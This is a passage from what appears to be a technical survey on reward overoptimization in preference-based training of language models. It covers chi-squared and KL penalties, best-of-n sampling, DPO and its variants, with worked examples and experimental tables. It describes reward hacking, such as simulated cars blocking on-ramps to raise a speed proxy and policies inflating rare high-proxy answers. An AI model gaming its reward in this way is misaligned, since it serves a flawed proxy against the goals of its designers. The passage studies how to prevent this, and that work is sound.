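The two policies differ by a factor of 4 in KL divergence and by a factor of more than 1,000 in $\chi^2$. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, while $\chi^2$ averages the ratio itself, so $\chi^2$ penalizes a large increase in a rare answer's probability much more heavily.

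To use the bound, a designer must know $r$ or a value it certainly exceeds. Estimating $r$ requires true rewards for a sample of the reference policy's behavior, and the sample must be large enough to include rare errors. In the example, a sample of 1,000 answers would usually contain no nonsense, and the estimated correlation would then be 1. The designer also needs to know the proxy's standard deviation and the divergence. The new policy must never do anything that has probability 0 under the reference policy. The true reward's standard deviation only scales the guaranteed gain, so it doesn't affect whether that gain is positive.

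The bound suggests maximizing the proxy value minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\lambda$ is the proxy's standard deviation times $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. The reference policy has a guaranteed gain of 0, so the exact maximizer does at least as well as the reference policy on the true reward, but it may not do better. For every $r$ between 0 and 1, the paper constructs an environment where some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a positive guaranteed gain.

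Laidlaw and his coauthors tested several penalties in five environments, using another reward model as the true reward for the chatbot. They estimated the divergence between occupancy measures with a classifier trained to tell the two policies' behavior apart. The table shows the median true reward over five runs:

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | $\chi^2$ on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
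|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Policies trained without a penalty earned less true reward than the reference policy in every environment. In the traffic simulation, for example, the proxy was average speed, and the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps so that highway traffic could flow freely.

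Most of the advantage over the usual penalty came from comparing occupancy measures instead of actions. In the glucose simulation, a controller that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy's actions but takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A chatbot that gives a single answer has no later states, so the two comparisons coincide and the only change is from KL to $\chi^2$, which made little difference. For each method, the table uses the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward, but a designer normally couldn't choose the weight this way. The paper also reports that $\chi^2$ penalties worked well over a wider range of weights.

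### Choosing the best of n samples

Best-of-$n$ sampling limits departure without an explicit penalty, because it can't make any answer more than $n$ times as likely as before. If no two answers have the same proxy reward, we can describe each answer by the fraction $u$ of reference answers that score below it. Under the reference policy $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. Under best-of-$n$ its density is $nu^{n-1}$, and therefore

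$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}, \qquad \chi^2 = \int_0^1 \big(nu^{n-1}\big)^2 du - 1 = \frac{(n-1)^2}{2n-1}.$$

Mroueh proves that these values are still upper bounds under weaker conditions, which allow ties. With $n = 1{,}000$, the KL divergence is 5.9 nats, but $\chi^2$ is about 499.

The correlation bound therefore stops giving a useful guarantee at fairly small $n$. If the proxy scores are Gaussian and $r = 0.9$, it guarantees a true gain of about 0.71 standard deviations at $n = 8$. At $n = 100$ the guaranteed gain is −0.61, although the actual gain would be about 2.3 if the two rewards were jointly Gaussian. Under heavy tails, however, best-of-$n$ gives real protection because it can make each answer at most $n$ times as likely. The policy that exploited rewards above $10^6$ made those answers ten million times as likely, and best-of-$n$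 would need at least ten million samples to do the same.

A second regret bound from Huang and colleagues makes precise when best-of-$n$ comes close to the limit for all methods. Let $C_\infty$ be the largest factor by which a good policy $\pi^*$ raises the probability of any answer, with $C$ and the proxy's error $\varepsilon$ as in the previous section. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $n \ge C_\infty$, the regret relative to $\pi^*$ is, up to constant factors, at most

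$$e^{-n/C_\infty} + \sqrt n\,\varepsilon.$$

Setting $n$ near $C_\infty\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ gives a regret of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{C_\infty\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$. When $C_\infty$ is close to the average coverage $C$, this regret matches the limit for all methods up to a logarithmic factor. In the nonsense example, $C_\infty = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, so $n$ is about 46 samples. Best-of-46 has an average true reward of 0.893, compared with 0.9 for always giving good answers. For some policies, $C_\infty$ is exponentially larger than $C$, and the regret of best-of-$n$ can be much larger than the limit.

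A designer who knows neither $C_\infty$ nor $\varepsilon$ has to find a good $n$ by experiment. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which the true reward has at most one turning point as $n$ grows. If the true reward rises at first, it may later fall, but it won't rise again after that. The designer can therefore measure the true reward on a sample while increasing $n$ and stop at the first clear decline.

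Soft best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ answers and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{\tilde r/\beta}$. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that its divergence from the KL-regularized optimum $\pi_\beta$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Drawing more samples therefore moves the policy toward $\pi_\beta$ instead of toward the single highest score, but the policy also inherits any weakness of $\pi_\beta$. Huang and coauthors cite an earlier proof that in some problems no choice of $\beta$ lets $\pi_\beta$ reach the limit for all methods.

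Their own method, which penalizes $C$, samples approximately from the optimum for the equivalent $\chi^2$ penalty,

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\tilde r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The multiplier now grows linearly with the proxy reward, where the KL penalty's grows exponentially. In the nonsense example with $\beta = 0.01$, the KL-regularized optimum gives nonsense 96% of the time. The $\chi^2$-regularized one does so 0.2% of the time and has a true reward of 0.898, and nonsense takes over completely only when $\beta$ falls to 0.00001.

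## Direct preference optimization

The methods described so far fit a reward and then optimize a policy against it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduces DPO, which merges the two stages. DPO trains the language model directly on raters' choices, with an ordinary classification loss. It needs no separate reward model and samples no new answers during training.

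### How a policy encodes a reward

The closed-form optimum of the KL-penalized objective turns a reward into a policy. DPO runs the formula backwards. If $\pi$ is the optimum for the reward $r$, taking logarithms gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\ln Z(x).$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, so $\beta\ln Z(x)$ cancels, as any per-prompt constant does. The probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

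$$\sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right).$$

DPO trains the policy to make the observed choices as likely as possible under this formula. Its loss is the average of $-\ln\sigma(\cdot)$ over the comparisons, with the chosen answer as $y_1$. The term $\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the policy's implicit reward. For example, suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training doubles the probability of one answer and halves that of another. Their implicit rewards then differ by $0.1\ln 4 \approx 0.14$, which corresponds to a prediction that raters choose the first answer 53% of the time. For a prediction of 73%, training must change the ratio of the two probabilities by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000.

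### What the equivalence guarantees

Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. They prove that if $\beta > 0$ and the reference policy gives every answer a positive probability, each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one of the form $\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Subtracting $\beta\ln Z(x)$ from any reward in the class gives the reward of this form. The class can't contain a second one, because if two policies' implicit rewards differed by $f(x)$, one policy would be the other multiplied by $e^{f(x)/\beta}$. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so $f(x) = 0$.

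Searching over all policies is therefore the same as searching over all rewards. Suppose raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, the policy can represent any distribution over answers, and the comparisons link all the answers. With unlimited data, DPO then finds the KL-penalized optimum for the true reward, as fitting a reward and then optimizing it would. With limited data, it finds the penalized optimum for the fitted reward, so errors in that reward affect the policy.

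In the original experiments, DPO did at least as well as the two-stage method. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of forum posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. The largest models had about 6 billion parameters.

### When raters always agree

Suppose the reference policy gives answers A and B equally often, and raters choose A in four of five comparisons. With $\beta = 1$, DPO raises the probability of A to 80%, and with $\beta = 10$ only to 53%. But if raters choose A all five times, a larger gap between the implicit rewards always lowers the loss. The probability of A tends to 100% for every $\beta$, so the penalty has no effect. An unrestricted reward model would also fit an infinite gap, but developers can cap its scores before optimizing.

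Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues identified this problem and proposed identity preference optimization (IPO). *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes their general objective, which maximizes the average of $\Psi(q)$ minus the KL penalty, where $q$ is the probability that an answer wins a comparison. DPO corresponds to the log-odds $\Psi(q) = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, which has no upper limit. IPO uses $\Psi(q) = q$ and minimizes the average of

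$$\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y^w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w\mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y^l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

IPO sets a finite target for the gap. If raters always choose A, IPO gives A a probability of 62% with $\beta = 1$ and 51% with $\beta = 10$.

However, *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO, like DPO, controls only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. IPO doesn't keep either probability close to its reference value, so both can fall together.

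### Answers that nobody compared

*Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024) finds that DPO's loss lowers the probability of rejected answers faster than it raises the probability of preferred ones. The loss depends on the logarithm of each probability, and logarithms change fastest near zero. If the preferred and rejected answers both lose probability, other answers must gain it.

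A small example shows where the probability can go. Suppose that a policy has one adjustable number $\theta$, which controls how formal its answers are. It multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $e^{\theta f}$ and rescales, where the formality $f$ is 1 for answer A, 0 for B and 3 for C. Raters compare only A and B, and they choose A 80% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, training has these effects:

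| $\theta$ | Loss | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.574 | 49% | 24% | 27% |
| 1 | 0.513 | 36% | 11% | 53% |
| 1.39 | 0.500 | 23% | 5% | 73% |

The loss falls to its minimum even as the preferred answer loses more than half its probability and C, an answer no rater has seen, becomes the most likely. This policy is right if the raters' true reward is proportional to formality and bad if they would find C absurdly stiff, but the loss is the same in both cases. A separate reward model that scored only formality would lead to the same policy.

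*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) argues that when the data contain only mediocre answers, it can be desirable for DPO to lower the probability of both answers in a pair, since this lets the policy extrapolate to better ones. But the paper also proves that DPO can't guarantee convergence to the optimal policy without global coverage. Global coverage means that no policy makes any answer more than $C_{\max}$ times as likely as the reference policy does, where $C_{\max}$ is a fixed number. If every policy is allowed, $C_{\max}$ must be at least the number of possible answers, which is astronomically large for a language model.

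The two-stage method needs only local coverage, where the limit applies to policies within some KL divergence of the reference policy. It needs less coverage than DPO because reinforcement learning draws answers from the current policy, so it can measure the divergence and penalize it. DPO's loss depends only on answers in the dataset. If the reference policy never gave answer C, a policy that often gave it would have infinite divergence, but DPO's loss wouldn't reflect this.

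Local coverage can still be weak, because a small KL divergence allows a huge increase in a rare answer's probability. Song and colleagues therefore have to assume that $C_{\max}$ is reasonably small for nearby policies. They also propose a hybrid, HyPO, which trains on the DPO loss but estimates the KL penalty from the model's own samples, without requiring new labels. On the same summarization task, HyPO had a higher win rate and a lower divergence than DPO.

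### When the policy can't express the reward

Real language models have far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so they can't represent every distribution. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that in this case DPO finds the reward, among those the model can express, whose predicted choices are closest to the raters'. The distance is a KL divergence that weights each pair of answers by how often it appears in the data, so the result can depend on which pairs the developers collected.

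In their example, three answers have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy gives them probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, starting from $\theta = 0$. Its implicit rewards are then $\beta\theta$, $-\beta\theta$ and 0, up to a constant, so it can't raise the first two answers together. If nearly all comparisons are between answers 1 and 3, DPO matches the true difference of 1 by setting $\beta\theta = 1$. This makes the best answer less likely. With $\beta = 10$ and unlimited data, the outcomes are:

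| Method and most common comparison | $\theta$ | Average reward | Average reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DPO, answers 1 and 3 | 0.1 | 0.968 | 0.935 |
| DPO, answers 1 and 2 | −0.05 | 1.017 | 1.009 |
| DPO, answers 2 and 3 | −0.2 | 1.073 | 0.941 |
| True reward, then optimization | −0.05 | 1.017 | 1.009 |

DPO reaches the right policy on only one of the three datasets. Another leaves the model worse than before training, and the third moves it further than the penalty justifies. The reference policy gives each answer a probability of one third, so global coverage holds with $C_{\max} = 3$. Coverage is therefore not sufficient when the policy can't fit the raters' choices.

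Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each answer in the data. These numbers can change the rewards only in ways that wouldn't affect the policy that two-stage optimization finds near the reference policy. In the example, one such change adds the same amount to answers 1 and 2. Adding 1.5 to both and setting $\beta\theta = -0.5$ reproduces the true rewards exactly, so AuxDPO finds $\theta = -0.05$ whichever pairs are most common. The theory holds for large $\beta$, which keeps the policy near its starting point. In an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, training on the general-purpose UltraFeedback data raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, from 25% to 27% with DPO and to 39% with AuxDPO.

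### Preferences without a score

A larger model can reduce this kind of misfit, but it can't help if the preferences themselves don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose that raters prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 80% of the time. These preferences have a consistent order, yet no scores fit them. Each 80% preference requires a score difference of 1.39, so A would have to score 2.77 above C and win 94% of their comparisons rather than 80%.

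*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li et al., 2026) measures this misfit by adding up the log-odds around each triangle of answers, here $1.39 + 1.39 - 1.39 = 1.39$. The sum is always 0 for Bradley-Terry preferences. The paper bounds DPO's excess loss by one term for the limits of the model and another for the average squared sum around triangles. Larger networks can make the first term arbitrarily small but leave the second unchanged. This limit also applies to separate reward models that give each answer a single score.

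They also prove that a low loss implies good agreement with raters. If the loss is within 0.005 of the lowest possible, the share of comparisons that the policy predicts correctly is within 10 percentage points of the best possible. But a prediction counts as correct if training only raised the preferred answer's probability relative to the other one's. The final policy in the formality example has the best possible score on this measure, yet it answers C 73% of the time.

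### A χ² penalty in one line

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, address poor coverage by changing one line of DPO. Their method, χPO, replaces the logarithm $\ln z$ of the probability ratio $z = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with

$$\phi(z) = z + \ln z.$$

This comes from adding a $\chi^2$ penalty to the KL penalty. The optimum then satisfies $r = \beta\phi(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a per-prompt constant that cancels as before. The $\chi^2$ penalty alone can push probabilities to exactly 0, where this equation fails, but the KL term prevents that.

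If rewards range from 0 to 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the KL-penalized optimum can make an answer about 22,000 times as likely as the reference policy does. Under the combined penalty the limit is of order $1 + 1/\beta = 11$. Huang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and a suitable $\beta$, the regret relative to a policy $\pi^*$ is at most of order

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

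Here $C$ is the average of $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the answers that $\pi^*$ gives, as in the previous two sections, not the maximum $C_{\max}$. The symbol $n$ is the number of comparisons, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class, $R$ is the largest reward, and $V$ bounds the differences between implicit rewards. Only $\pi^*$ needs coverage, whereas the corresponding bounds for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy in the class. The theorem assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, comparisons of answers sampled from the reference policy, and a policy class that contains the penalized optimum, so it doesn't remove the problems in the previous two subsections.

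Their main example has a safe answer worth 0.5, which the reference policy gives half the time. Two rare answers each have probability $1/(2n)$. One is worth 1 and the other 0, and the learner doesn't know which is which. A worthless fourth answer takes the remaining probability. With $n = 1{,}000$, there is a 14% chance that no comparison includes either rare answer, and the learner may then guess wrong. If it does, the two methods behave as follows:

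| $\beta$ | DPO: safe answer | DPO: bad rare answer | χPO: safe answer | χPO: bad rare answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 94% | 3% | 87% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 87% | 13% | 96% | 0.3% |
| 0.05 | 4% | 96% | 99% | 0.5% |
| 0.02 | 0% | 100% | 99% | 1.2% |

A large $\beta$ leaves some probability on the worthless fourth answer, while a small $\beta$ exposes DPO to the wrong guess. The same $\beta$ doesn't give DPO and χPO equally strong penalties, but χPO also does better when each method uses its best $\beta$.

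Huang and colleagues tested both methods on the summarization task with a language model of 1 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged the results against a baseline:

| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The difference is within the noise at DPO's usual setting (first row), but χPO tolerates longer training and a weaker penalty better than DPO does.

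*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar guarantee without needing to know which policy produced the compared answers. The method trains several policies on separate parts of the data and combines them by a worst-case rule that favors answers on which they agree. The guarantee covers only the tabular case, where the policy has a separate parameter for each answer.

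Without the Bradley-Terry assumption, no method that uses a fixed dataset can have this type of guarantee. Huang and colleagues construct two sets of preferences that agree on everything the data cover, even though the data cover a best policy for each set. Any algorithm must therefore do badly on at least one set.

### New answers, new labels

Developers can also improve coverage by collecting more data during training. In the formality example, the trained policy answers C 73% of the time. If raters compared pairs of its new answers, about 40% of the pairs would contain C and either A or B, and the next round of training could correct a wrong extrapolation. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such online feedback reduces overoptimization but say it is costly and often impractical.

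Sampling from the current policy gives some protection even without new labels. Shang and colleagues show that in a short policy gradient run, errors on very unlikely answers do little harm. DPO lacks this protection because its updates depend on the answers in the dataset, however unlikely the current policy is to give them. But in a longer policy gradient run, more samples scored by the same reward model only reinforce an overrated answer, and correcting the mistake takes new labels.
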